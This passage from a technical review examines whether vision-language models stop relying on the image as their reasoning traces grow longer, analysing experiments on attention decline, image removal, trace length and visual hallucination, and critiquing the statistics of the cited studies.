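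These results may not carry over to reasoning traces. The inserted text was deliberately irrelevant, while a reasoning trace contains many facts the model needs, including some it has copied from the image. The lengths also differ, since 8,000 tokens is far more than the few hundred over which most of the drop occurs. The benefit was also smaller on mathematics. Across the three versions of RoPE, accuracy changed by −0.33 to +2.96 points on the two mathematical benchmarks, MathVision and MathVista, and by +2.88 to +11.08 points on POPE, which asks whether an object is present.

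### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention even though they carry little meaning. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) traces them to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention weight has to go somewhere, and the first tokens of the sequence are a convenient place because every later token can attend to them. This may partly explain why the FastV paper found that the average system-prompt token in LLaVA-1.5 received about 500 times as much attention as the average image token.

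A sink at the start of the sequence keeps attention to the image low from the first word the model writes, so it doesn't explain a decline. For sinks to cause the decline, new ones have to form as the model writes. Shukla and Kira report that punctuation marks and short connecting words such as "and" attract disproportionate attention, and a long reasoning trace contains hundreds of them.

In the earlier example, generated tokens had to draw 11 times the weight of a prompt token on average. If one in ten were a sink and the other nine each drew the same weight as a prompt token, each sink would need about 101 times that weight. This factor is large, but smaller than the 500-fold gap in LLaVA-1.5. An easy way to test this explanation would be to measure attention to punctuation and to content words separately in an open model's trace.

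Shukla and Kira found that 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five tokens of a sink. On its own, this is weak evidence that sinks cause errors. Their method counts a token as a sink if it is on a list of punctuation marks and connecting words, which are common in any text. If one appeared every six tokens, 83% of all tokens would come within five tokens of one, whether or not they were errors. The 88.4% therefore needs to be compared with the same figure for correct statements.

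Attention sinks also make a drop in attention to the image harder to interpret. If a head was getting nothing useful from the image tokens, the model loses nothing when that head's attention weight moves to a sink such as a comma. The comma may even carry some visual information, since Shukla and Kira describe sinks as collecting context from earlier tokens.

### Training

Reasoning training can't be the original cause, because the decline also occurs in models without it, such as *IKOD*'s captioning models and the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL. Training could still make the decline steeper. In the three models that *IKOD* examined more closely, attention to the image fell in 91% to 99.5% of heads, as one would expect if the cause affects the whole network.

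One plausible cause is distillation from text-only reasoners. A model that has never processed an image writes traces in which every fact comes from earlier text, so a vision-language model trained on them gets no examples of looking back at an image. The published evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Text-only distillation improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy, but that result doesn't show how such traces affect attention. A direct test would be to train copies of the same base model on two sets of traces of equal length, one from a text-only teacher and one from a teacher that uses images, and compare how attention to the image changes as the text grows.

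The other possible cause is a reward that checks only the final answer. Jian and colleagues compared OpenVLThinker with its base model but couldn't isolate the effect of this reward. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much training with such a reward uses images. They train models with GRPO on problems that lack the information needed to solve them, an approach they call Hallucination-as-Cue.

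Zhang and colleagues took about 2,100 geometry problems and corrupted them in three ways: replacing every diagram with a blank image, replacing it with a random image from the dataset, or removing the conditions and the question from the text. The model had to invent what was missing, and was still rewarded whenever its answer happened to be right. They then tested the trained models on four mathematical benchmarks with the correct images and text.

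| Training | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Normal GRPO | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| Blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| Random images | 42.45% | 54.23% |
| Text removed | 42.34% | 53.51% |

Training on blank images produced half of the normal improvement in the smaller model and 86% of it in the larger, 7B model. Random images did slightly better than the correct ones in the 7B model, but the 0.71-point lead is too small to mean much. When the researchers trained the 7B model on two other datasets, blank images also worked nearly as well as real ones, or slightly better. Most of the 7B model's improvement from this training therefore didn't require seeing the right picture.

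Zhang and colleagues' tests with blank images don't clearly support their conclusion that current reinforcement learning leads models to rely more on textual priors. Removing the images at test time lowered accuracy by 21.69 points for the 7B base model and 22.84 points for the normally trained model. Each lost about 43% of its accuracy, so the trained model relied on the image as much as the base model did. The study also can't show whether training makes reliance on the image fade later in a trace, because it measured accuracy rather than attention and the images were missing from the first token.

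Rewarding only the final answer seems mainly to improve reasoning from text, and it gives the model little incentive to attend more to the image. The results fit this explanation better than the stronger claim that such training teaches the model to attend less. On MathVerse, a benchmark that presents the same problems with more or less of the information in the text, normal GRPO improved the 7B model by 4.95 points when the text contained the most information and by 0.76 to 1.90 points in the three versions with less.

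## Does the model still need the image late in its reasoning?

Attention weights can't show whether a model still depends on the image. A small weight on the right image token can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and a large weight on a patch of blank background may change nothing.

In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well attention predicts which parts of an image will be useful later. They divided the pictures from 200 conversations into 4×4 grids. For each region, they compared the attention it received during the first question with how much removing it lowered the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to the correct answers later on. The two were slightly negatively correlated (−0.10), and keeping the regions with the most attention worked worse than keeping random ones. Attention may be a better guide within a single problem,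 because each new question in a conversation can concern something else in the picture. Still, low attention at one point doesn't prove that the model can do without the image later.

Researchers therefore take the image away and measure what changes.

### Removing the image partway through a trace

Sun and colleagues had QVQ-72B-Preview solve each problem normally, then divided its trace into eight parts of equal token length. They kept the first $k$ parts, for $k$ from 0 to 7, and had the model continue from there without the image. The questions came from MathVista, excluding the 30.9% that the model could answer from the text alone.

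Sun and colleagues measured an accuracy of 43.1 when the model had the image throughout its reasoning and 40.9 when they removed it halfway. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20%. They conclude that the model relies too heavily on its own text in the second half of its reasoning.

The early figure is hard to interpret because the loss of 20 could mean points or percent. Accuracy would fall from 43.1 to about 23 in the first case and about 34 in the second. Both are higher than expected if the image was removed before the first word, which should reduce accuracy to nearly zero because the set excludes questions the model had answered without the image. Either "early" refers to a somewhat later cut, or the model guessed some of these questions right on its second attempt.

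Sun and colleagues also describe the forgetting as "near-exponential", with the loss from removing the image following

$$\Delta(k) \propto e^{-k}$$

They present this next to the results without a fitted constant or a measure of fit, and it can't be right as written. It makes the loss shrink by a factor of about 2.72 with each eighth of the trace. Given a loss of 2.2 points at $k = 4$, the loss would be 44 points at $k = 1$ and 120 points at $k = 0$, but the model had only 43.1 to lose. A slower exponential, $e^{-0.55k}$, would fit losses of 20 points at $k = 0$ and 2.2 at $k = 4$, but an exponential can be fitted to any two such losses. The numbers they report show only that the loss is much smaller halfway through than near the start.

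### Comparing the next token with and without the image

Accuracy changes only if the final answer does. Jian and colleagues looked for smaller effects by computing the model's next-token probabilities twice at each position, with the image ($p$) and without it ($q$), and taking the Hellinger distance between them, as Favero and colleagues had done for captions:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{i} \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

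The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the model is about to write the size of angle ADB in the triangle problem, and only "100" and "90" are possible. With the diagram, it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without it, the language prior takes over and the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The distance is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{(0.949 - 0.447)^2 + (0.316 - 0.894)^2} \approx 0.54$$

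The table adds two more invented cases, both from later in a trace.

| What the model is about to write | With the image | Without the image | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle ADB, read from the diagram | "100" 0.90, "90" 0.10 | "100" 0.20, "90" 0.80 | 0.54 |
| The final answer, with both angles already in the text | "40" 0.98, "50" 0.02 | "40" 0.96, "50" 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Angle ADB, after wrongly writing that AD is an altitude | "100" 0.05, "90" 0.95 | "100" 0.04, "90" 0.96 | 0.02 |

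Jian and colleagues found that the average distance on MMMU fell sharply as the response grew, and was lower in OpenVLThinker-7B than in its base model. In captions, the drop comes very early. Favero and colleagues also compared how LLaVA ranked candidate tokens with and without the image. After about 30 tokens, its top choice with the image ranked, on average, near the top without it.

A low distance can be harmless, as in the second row of the table, or harmful, as in the third.

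An average can also hide a few tokens that depend heavily on the image. Jian and colleagues argue that this happens in Reflection-V, a model they trained to recheck the image. Its average distance fell, but the upper edge of the confidence band around the average hardly fell. They infer that the model relies on the image just as much when it rechecks, but rechecks less often. However, a confidence band can also widen because fewer traces last that long, which would keep its upper edge high. Measuring the distance at the rechecking passages would be more convincing.

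### Late cuts and short answers

Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the image tokens from the KV cache in every layer after the model had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens. Three of their 32 combinations of model and benchmark show how much the results vary:

| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath (mathematics) | 72.30 | 64.60 | 69.89 | 71.67 | 71.95 |
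| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista (logic puzzles) | 51.56 | 27.90 | 35.49 | 45.98 | 47.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.82 | 73.92 | 73.61 | 73.92 | 73.82 |

They conclude that the loss becomes minimal around token 200. But many answers have ended by then, so deleting the image cannot affect them. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged only 109 tokens on HallusionBench. Because the models always chose the most probable token, these finished answers are identical to those in the normal run and count as unharmed. When the image was deleted at token 300, seven of the eight models scored exactly the same on HallusionBench as with the image kept.

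Sammani and Deligiannis also report the average share of the prompt that each cut removed. They count it as zero when an answer ended before the cut or grew longer than it would have been with the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HallusionBench, this share drops from 53.5% at 50 tokens to 1.3% at 200 and 0.1% at 300, so the late cuts there barely tested whether the model still needed the image.

On WeMath, the same model's figure drops from 32.0% with the cut at 50 tokens to 11.1% with the cut at 200, so its recovery is probably also partly an artefact. For example, if only a fifth of the answers ran past token 200, the overall loss of 0.63 points would mean a loss of about 3 points among the answers the cut affected.

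For Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, the share was still 37.5% at 200 tokens, so the cut affected many answers, and accuracy remained 5.6 points below normal. This is the clearest sign in the study that a model still needed the image late in its answer. Qwen3-VL-2B had a similar share (38.8%) but lost only 1.6 points, so this isn't a general rule, although the smaller model's normal accuracy of 33.71 also left less room for a drop.

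The cut at 50 tokens is more informative because most answers were still in progress. Qwen3-VL-32B lost nearly half its accuracy on LogicVista, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost none on HallusionBench, even though at least 53.5% of its answers there must have still been in progress. HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions, and within 50 tokens a model can apparently get what it needs from the image to answer one.

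Sammani and Deligiannis call their models "Qwen3-VL", which could mean either the ordinary or the thinking versions. The short answers and the 2,048-token limit suggest that they used the ordinary versions, so their results are weak evidence about long reasoning.

### The same test on longer traces

In *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos While They Reason?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the test on much longer traces, using videos instead of single images. Their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote more than 3,000 tokens per question on average. They hid the video after a fixed number of tokens, as in *Reasoning with Fewer Eyes*, a method for saving computation.

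On questions about lectures (VideoMMMU), accuracy was 85.8% with the video available throughout. Hiding the video before the first word lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. The drop was 14.3 points when the video was hidden after 64 tokens, 10.0 after 128 and 5.0 after 256. Hiding it after 512 tokens, about 15% of the average trace, produced no measured loss. On questions about short films (Video-Holmes), hiding the video earlier than token 512 lowered accuracy by only 3.3 to 6.1 points, and hiding it at token 512 again produced no measured loss. The margin of error at that point was about 2 points on both benchmarks, so a small loss remains possible.

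They also tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which is certainly a thinking model. Hiding the video after a median of roughly 240 tokens on the lectures raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and hiding it after a median of 306 tokens on the films lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Both changes were within the margin of error, but 37% of the film responses had finished before the video was hidden.

In these tests, the models needed the image mostly in the first few hundred tokens. This was true even for videos, perhaps because the questions were multiple choice and a few written observations were enough to choose between four options. Li and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks with fine spatial detail may benefit from keeping part of the video.

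### What stays behind when the image tokens are gone

Deleting image tokens from the KV cache doesn't remove everything the model got from the image. The question usually comes after the image, so its tokens have already attended to the image by the time the model starts writing. Their keys and values can hold visual information, and they stay in the cache after the deletion.

When Li and colleagues hid the video before the model wrote its first word, Qwen3.6-27B still scored 69.0% on the lectures, against 57.8% when the prompt had never contained the video. On the films, it scored 65.3% and 46.8%. Some of the difference could come from this model's unusual design, in which three-quarters of the layers keep a running summary of everything so far instead of a KV cache. But most of it came from information about the video carried by the question's text. On questions for which the video mattered,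 the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.58 when it had to answer immediately. Blocking the question and instructions from attending to the video lowered this to 0.33, close to the 0.31 it gave with no video at all.

*Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (2024) had already used a similar transfer to save computation. Its method removes the image tokens at the first layer where doing so changes the output little enough, so the deeper layers process only text tokens.

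Sammani and Deligiannis's test therefore shows whether the model still needs the image tokens, but not whether the written text alone is enough. Sun and colleagues' test is stricter because, as they describe it, the model receives the first part of its trace as a new prompt without the image, so only the words carry over. That makes their small loss at the halfway point stronger evidence that the text was enough.

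Text tokens retain only some of the information in an image. Chen, Chen and colleagues used 80 pictures, each containing two facts, and wrote conversations in which the assistant stated only one of them. They asked about each fact with and without access to the image. Once a fact had been stated, the text largely replaced the image, reducing the image's value for the later answer in 79 of the 80 pictures. They found no reliable trace of the unstated facts in the keys and values of the assistant's reply, even though the model had access to the whole picture while processing that reply.

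This seems to conflict with the finding about question tokens, but the timing differs. In the video experiment, the question tokens attended to the video directly and could pick out the details needed to answer. In the conversations, the model processed the assistant's reply before anyone had asked about the second fact. The same problem can arise in a reasoning trace if a later step needs a detail that neither the question nor the earlier steps required, such as whether line AD is perpendicular to BC.

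### The case that the image is already in the text

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's own text can replace the image. They tested Qwen3.6-27B on two video benchmarks, one of lectures and one of films. The model first wrote timestamped notes on whatever the question required, and then the researchers hid the video. The notes had a median length of 169 tokens on one benchmark and 200 on the other. Accuracy was 83.2% on the lectures and 70.9% on the films, compared with 85.8% and 71.3% when the video was available throughout the model's reasoning.

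They also hid the video at the same point after ordinary reasoning instead of notes, and accuracy was 81.2% and 67.1%. The model could see the video for the same number of tokens in both cases, so the 3.8-point difference on the films must come from what it wrote. The 2-point difference on the lectures is within the margin of error.

The model's answers depended on its notes. When the researchers replaced them with notes on a different video, accuracy fell by 22.2 points on the lectures and 17.0 on the films, to below the level with no notes. When they gave the model its own notes in a new prompt that never included the video, it scored 22.0 points higher on the lectures and 19.3 higher on the films than with the question alone.

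In another test, they stopped ordinary traces partway through and made the model answer immediately. Hiding the video at that point barely changed accuracy, even at the start of the trace. But accuracy fell when they hid the video early and let the model keep reasoning. The model was using the video to write the next part of its trace, and the trace then determined the answer.

This last result comes from questions the model had answered correctly with the video and incorrectly when the video was hidden from the start. The reasoning traces for these questions presumably contain few serious misreadings. They show that a model with good notes can stop consulting the video, but not what it does when its notes are wrong.

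### The case that the model neglects the image

In Sun and colleagues' tests, QVQ-72B-Preview got 56.9% of the questions wrong even with the image available throughout. Some of those errors must have come from misreading the picture, and the model had the second half of the trace to look again. Yet keeping the image for that half raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. The transcription argument explains why correct traces stay correct without the image, but not why the model corrects so few of its mistakes when it can still see the picture.

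Models can also fail to use information that they are able to read. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) asked a model the same questions about articles presented as text and as pictures of text. The model recovered 98.7% of the words when asked to transcribe the pictures. For questions it answered correctly from the text but incorrectly from the picture, it could transcribe 93.3% of the sentences containing the relevant evidence almost perfectly, hardly less than the 94.8% for questions it got right both ways. Unreadable text therefore can't account for most of these errors. However, the experiment doesn't show when the failure happens, and the model may have overlooked the evidence from the beginning rather than late in its reasoning.

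Neglecting the image is harmful only if later steps would benefit from it. *VisionPulse* reports that they would, because only a few image tokens are critical at each step and the critical ones change as the reasoning proceeds. A description written at the start could easily leave out a detail that becomes important later. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) also found that showing the model the image again during its reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.5%.

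*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) offers weaker evidence that the model still needs the image late in its reasoning. In its experiments, the models stopped processing image tokens partway through their layers. With the most severe cuts, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were less accurate when they wrote out a chain of reasoning than when they answered in a single token. The paper's explanation is that reasoning draws on the image repeatedly. But the restriction applied from the first word, so a single early misreading carried through the chain would have the same effect.

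### Why unchanged accuracy fits both views

Removing the image halfway through a model's reasoning can leave its score unchanged whether or not rechecking the image would have helped. Suppose a model gets 43 of 100 questions right both with and without the removal. Every trace may already have contained all the relevant facts, and the 57 errors may have come from faulty algebra that rechecking the image couldn't fix. Or the 57 traces may have contained misreadings that rechecking would have fixed, but the model never did so.

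To tell them apart, researchers would have to control what the trace contains when the image is removed. In the triangle problem, they could give the model a half-finished trace with angle ADB given either correctly, as 100°, or incorrectly, as 90°, and let it continue with or without the diagram.

| Angle ADB in the trace | Diagram | Answer if the model rechecks the image when needed | Answer if it neglects the image |
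|---|---|---|---|
| 100° (correct) | Kept or removed | 40° | 40° |
| 90° (wrong) | Removed | 50° | 50° |
| 90° (wrong) | Kept | 40° | 50° |

Only the last row separates the two views. Ordinary image-removal tests mix cases from all the rows in unknown proportions, and a model that writes mostly correct traces will show little change whether or not it rechecks the image.

Li and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave the model false information by swapping in notes about a different video, but they hid the original video afterwards, which corresponds to the middle row. Repeating the experiment with the original video visible would show whether the model detects the mismatch. Such notes are an easy case, though, because almost every line would be wrong. A single wrong angle in an otherwise accurate trace would be closer to the errors models make.

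Existing evidence suggests that models can go back to the image, at least when someone tells them to. In the conversations Chen, Chen and colleagues studied, access to the picture helped considerably when a later question was about a fact that nobody had stated. In a reasoning trace, the model has to prompt itself, which may work less well. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* cites a finding by Shi and colleagues (2026) that a model's self-reflection raises attention to the image far less than an instruction from the user does.

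## Do longer reasoning traces produce more visual hallucination?

This question combines two comparisons, one between a reasoning model and its base model and the other between a single model's longer and shorter traces. The results can differ because reasoning training changes a model's weights as well as the length of its answers. Small reasoning models from 2025 did worse than their base models on mainly perceptual questions, but often did better on benchmarks that mix perception with reasoning. Within a single model, accuracy tends to rise at first as reasoning gets longer, then fall by a few points.

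### Reasoning models against their base models

Liu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with their shared base model, Qwen2.5-VL, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks that mainly test visual perception: MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL. At both sizes, every reasoning model did worse overall than its base model. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

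The kind of training also mattered. On four perception benchmarks, the base model scored highest, followed by models trained only with reinforcement learning, then models given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the "reasoning paradigm itself" raises hallucination. But the published models they compared also differed in training data, and they acknowledge that they didn't retrain any themselves. Further training on a narrow set of mathematics problems could weaken a model's perception even if the model never wrote a long trace.

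The scores in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* look different, although they come from models in the same family. The last row shows scores for a model that the researchers trained themselves with ordinary GRPO.

| Model | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 54.9 | 50.0 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 61.4 | 49.5 |
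| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after GRPO | 58.9 | 53.2 |

The table doesn't show a general drop in scores for the reasoning models. Three of the four beat the base model on HallusionBench, and two beat it on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and some scores come from other teams' papers, whose test conditions may differ.

The choice of benchmark may explain much of the disagreement. HallusionBench and MMStar both require reasoning about the picture, so better logic can make up for slightly worse perception. Results for the largest Qwen3-VL model fit this explanation. Its thinking version did better than the ordinary one on HallusionBench but worse on OCRBench, which mostly tests reading text in images.

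The 2025 pattern therefore holds only in part for Qwen3-VL, the newest model here with a published comparison of its thinking and ordinary versions. In *MM-THEBench*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. They turned on thinking for every model that had the setting, so their results can't show what thinking changes.

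These results do suggest that strong reasoning gives little protection against hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on the mathematics questions, while GLM-4.1V-Thinking scored 46.9%. On 200 questions from HallusionBench, they scored 70.0% and 71.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for later models.

### Making one model reason for longer or shorter

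Liu and colleagues also varied the length of reasoning within five of the models on six benchmarks. They steered the hidden states, appended "Wait", or capped the number of reasoning tokens. With all three methods, accuracy generally rose as the model reasoned more, then fell. The best length depended on the task, with models doing better with longer traces on the mathematics benchmark MathVista and with short or moderate ones on the hallucination benchmark MMHAL. The plotted curves cover up to 600 tokens for reasoning tasks and 300 for perception, so accuracy can start to fall within a few hundred tokens.

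Steering itself could produce the same curve. Liu and colleagues pushed the hidden states in both directions from their normal values, and a strong push either way may damage a model's output, whatever its length. Accuracy would then peak near the unsteered length and fall on both sides. The steering direction may also carry more than length, since they computed it from long and short answers to the test questions, and the long answers probably came from harder questions. The other two methods gave the same trend, which makes it less likely that steering damage explains everything.

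They also tested a condition called Zerothink, in which the model kept the format of a reasoning trace but left it empty. Accuracy fell on both perception and reasoning. If the trace itself made reasoning models perform worse than their base models, removing it should have helped. The result suggests that training had already changed how well the models perceive or answer, although accuracy may also have fallen because an empty trace is unfamiliar to a model that has learned to reason first.

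### RH-Bench and RH-AUC

Perception and reasoning performance peak at different trace lengths, so testing a model at only one length can make it look better or worse than it is. Liu and colleagues therefore built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions drawn from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o scores the open-ended perception answers from 0 to 6, and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination.

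They run a model at several reasoning lengths and record its reasoning accuracy $R$ and its perception accuracy $H$ at each. After rescaling both so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, they sort the $n$ points by $R$ and compute the area under the curve that joins them:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{R_{i+1} - R_i}{2}\,(H_{i+1} + H_i)$$

A high score means that the model's perception holds up at the lengths where its reasoning is good. Here is an invented model at three lengths:

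| Reasoning length | Reasoning accuracy | Rescaled ($R$) | Perception accuracy | Rescaled ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 40% | 0 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 200 tokens | 48% | 0.8 | 64% | 1 |
| 300 tokens | 50% | 1 | 56% | 0 |

The area is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0}{2}(0.5 + 1) + \frac{1 - 0.8}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$$

The rescaled values don't show how much perception accuracy changes. If the three perception accuracies were 60%, 60.4% and 59.6%, the rescaled values and the score of 0.7 would be the same, even though reasoning length would hardly affect this model's perception accuracy.

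That assumes Liu and colleagues rescale each model by its own lowest and highest values, which they don't specify. If they used the extremes across all models instead, a model whose reasoning accuracy varied over only a tenth of the overall range could never score above 0.1. The published scores run from 0.46 to 0.63, which makes rescaling within each model more likely.

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Average tokens per perception question | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
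|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 0.63 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| LLM-R1-3B | Reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 122 | 43.8% | 0.46 |

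RH-AUC is useful for comparing the shapes of two curves, but it doesn't rank models by how often they hallucinate. R1-OneVision-7B has the same RH-AUC as LLM-R1-3B despite being 7 points more accurate on perception. ThinkLite-VL-7B has the best perception accuracy of all nine models on RH-Bench but a middling RH-AUC.

Among the six 7B models, OpenVLThinker-7B and R1-OneVision-7B write the longest answers to perception questions and are the least accurate at perception. They are also the only two that had supervised fine-tuning, so their lower accuracy may not be an effect of length. The other four average between 90 and 140 tokens, and their accuracy varies only from 60.3% to 63.3%, with no clear trend by length.

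### Stopping the model early

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* measures the effect of reasoning length without changing the model's hidden states. The researchers had R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 reason normally, then cut the trace at a comma, full stop or line break and made the model answer immediately. They repeated this at different points to see how accuracy changes between no reasoning and the full trace, keeping the question and the text before the cut the same.

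Accuracy rose during the first part of the reasoning on all four benchmarks, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than 2% below its peak, which almost cancelled the gain over answering directly.

A drop of about 2% is also close to what chance could produce. HallusionBench has 1,129 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing the same questions at every stopping point reduces the noise in the comparison, but picking the highest of several noisy readings as the peak exaggerates the fall that follows. The traces weren't very long either, with Vision-R1 averaging 239 tokens on MMStar and 251 on HallusionBench.

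The researchers also tested perception directly during reasoning. They had GPT-5 write short true and false claims about each picture without seeing the question. They then inserted these claims at different points in the traces of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary model, and asked it to judge whether they were true. Its accuracy fell as the claims came later, until it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

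This is stronger evidence of weakening perception than the accuracy curves. The trace usually won't contain the information needed to judge a claim unrelated to the question, so the model has to get it from the image. However, a model in the middle of a calculation may be bad at judging any unrelated statement. Inserting claims that don't need a picture, such as "Paris is in France", would show how much of the decline comes from the interruption.

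### How many errors would an earlier stop prevent?

The researchers had GPT-5 assign a main cause to each of Vision-R1's wrong answers. It attributed 55.23% to perception and 33.05% to logic. They called an error recoverable if the model gave the right answer when stopped at an earlier point in its reasoning, and reported that 32.35% of the perceptual errors were recoverable. They take this as a sign that the model was initially on the right path and that further reasoning misled it.

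It is unclear whether the 32.35% is a share of perceptual errors or of all errors. In the paper's main text, it is a share of perceptual errors, which would make it 18% of all errors. But according to the introduction, most perceptual errors are recoverable. That would be true if the 32.35% were a share of all errors, because it would then cover 59% of perceptual errors.

Counting success at any earlier stop also rewards guessing. A model that guesses independently among four options at five stops will be right at least once with probability

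$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$$

On a yes/no question, the figure is 97%. The paper calls its measure "loose" and doesn't say how many stops lie behind the 32.35%. A trace of 250 tokens can easily contain a dozen commas and full stops. An appendix gives results for four fixed stops, though without saying whether they cover all errors or only the perceptual ones:

| Where the model stopped | 20% of the trace | 40% | 60% | 80% | Any of the four |
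|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors recovered | 4.5% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 7.6% | 15.4% |

The model can't have been guessing afresh on every question, because each stop would then recover about 25% of errors on four-option questions. But suppose it guesses on a quarter of the questions it gets wrong and repeats the same wrong answer on the rest. Each stop would recover 6.25% of errors, close to the average of 6.5% in the table. All four together would recover

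$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.75^4) \approx 17\%$$

which is slightly more than the real 15.4%. Guessing on a minority of questions could therefore produce roughly these numbers without any loss of perception. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since guessing alone wouldn't obviously make later stops recover more errors than early ones.

Perceptual errors on MMStar and HallusionBench were recoverable more often than those on MathVerse and LogicVista. The researchers conclude that reasoning does the most harm on visual tasks. But guessing would also make errors on HallusionBench recoverable more often, because its questions have only two possible answers.

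The recovery figures also don't count the correct answers that stopping earlier would make wrong. Vision-R1 gets about half of HallusionBench wrong. If stopping at 60% of the trace recovered 8.8% of those errors, accuracy would rise by about 4.4 points, provided no correct answers changed. The actual curve peaks only a little over 2% above its final value, so stopping early must also have made some correct answers wrong. The fall in accuracy from the peak reflects both kinds of change, so it measures the harm better than the recoverable share does.

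### Hallucinations inside the trace

A final answer can be right even if the trace contains false statements about the picture, so MM-THEBench also checks the trace. Its 1,340 questions, some of them about videos, come from existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning steps that each question requires, about four on average, and human annotators corrected them. The researchers then turned the steps into a marking scheme with items such as whether the model reads a title correctly. For each item that a trace fails, a judge model decides whether hallucination is the reason.

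By this measure, the 14 models lost between 4% and 10% of the available marks to hallucination on image questions. The true rate could be higher because the judge, Qwen3-32B, receives only text. It can detect when a trace contradicts the marking scheme, but it is unlikely to detect an invented detail that the scheme doesn't mention.

Huang, Yao and colleagues also calculated how closely hallucination is related to trace length in five models. They divided the length of each trace by the length of the reference solution, so that a trace wouldn't count as long just because the question needs many steps.

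| Model | Correlation of length with perceptual hallucination | Correlation of length with reasoning hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The paper describes the perceptual correlations as generally not significant, but its table marks four of the five as significant. They are still tiny, since even the largest, 0.12, means that length accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in perceptual hallucination. For reasoning hallucination, such as an invalid deduction, the highest figure is about 5%. If long traces went wrong mainly through visual forgetting, one would expect the perceptual correlations to be clearly larger than the reasoning ones, but in three of the five models they are smaller. Mistakes by the judge would weaken both kinds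 of correlation, and perhaps the perceptual ones more, since the judge can't see the image.

In Huang, Yao and colleagues' figures for eight models, traces with a perceptual hallucination ended in a wrong answer 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. This doesn't support the paper's statement that perceptual hallucinations "rarely lead to wrong answers". Reasoning hallucinations were more closely tied to wrong answers, with a range of 65% to 85%.

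### Visual distractors

Correlations across questions can't fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, because a model may write more and hallucinate more on a confusing picture. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* by comparing answers to the same question. They sampled five answers per question from each of four reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank, so that every rank covers the same questions.

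In reported cases of inverse scaling, longer answers are less accurate, but this doesn't prove that length causes errors. A model that has misread a picture may run into a contradiction and keep writing to resolve it, so the extra length could be a result of the error.

Their main experiment tests whether irrelevant objects in a picture make models reason longer, as irrelevant text does in language models. For a dataset called Idis, they started with 4,050 photographs of animals, vehicles and musical instruments and used an image generator to add one to four distractors, such as a birdcage next to a dog. They also added unrelated figures to diagrams in mathematics problems, or irrelevant sentences to the questions.

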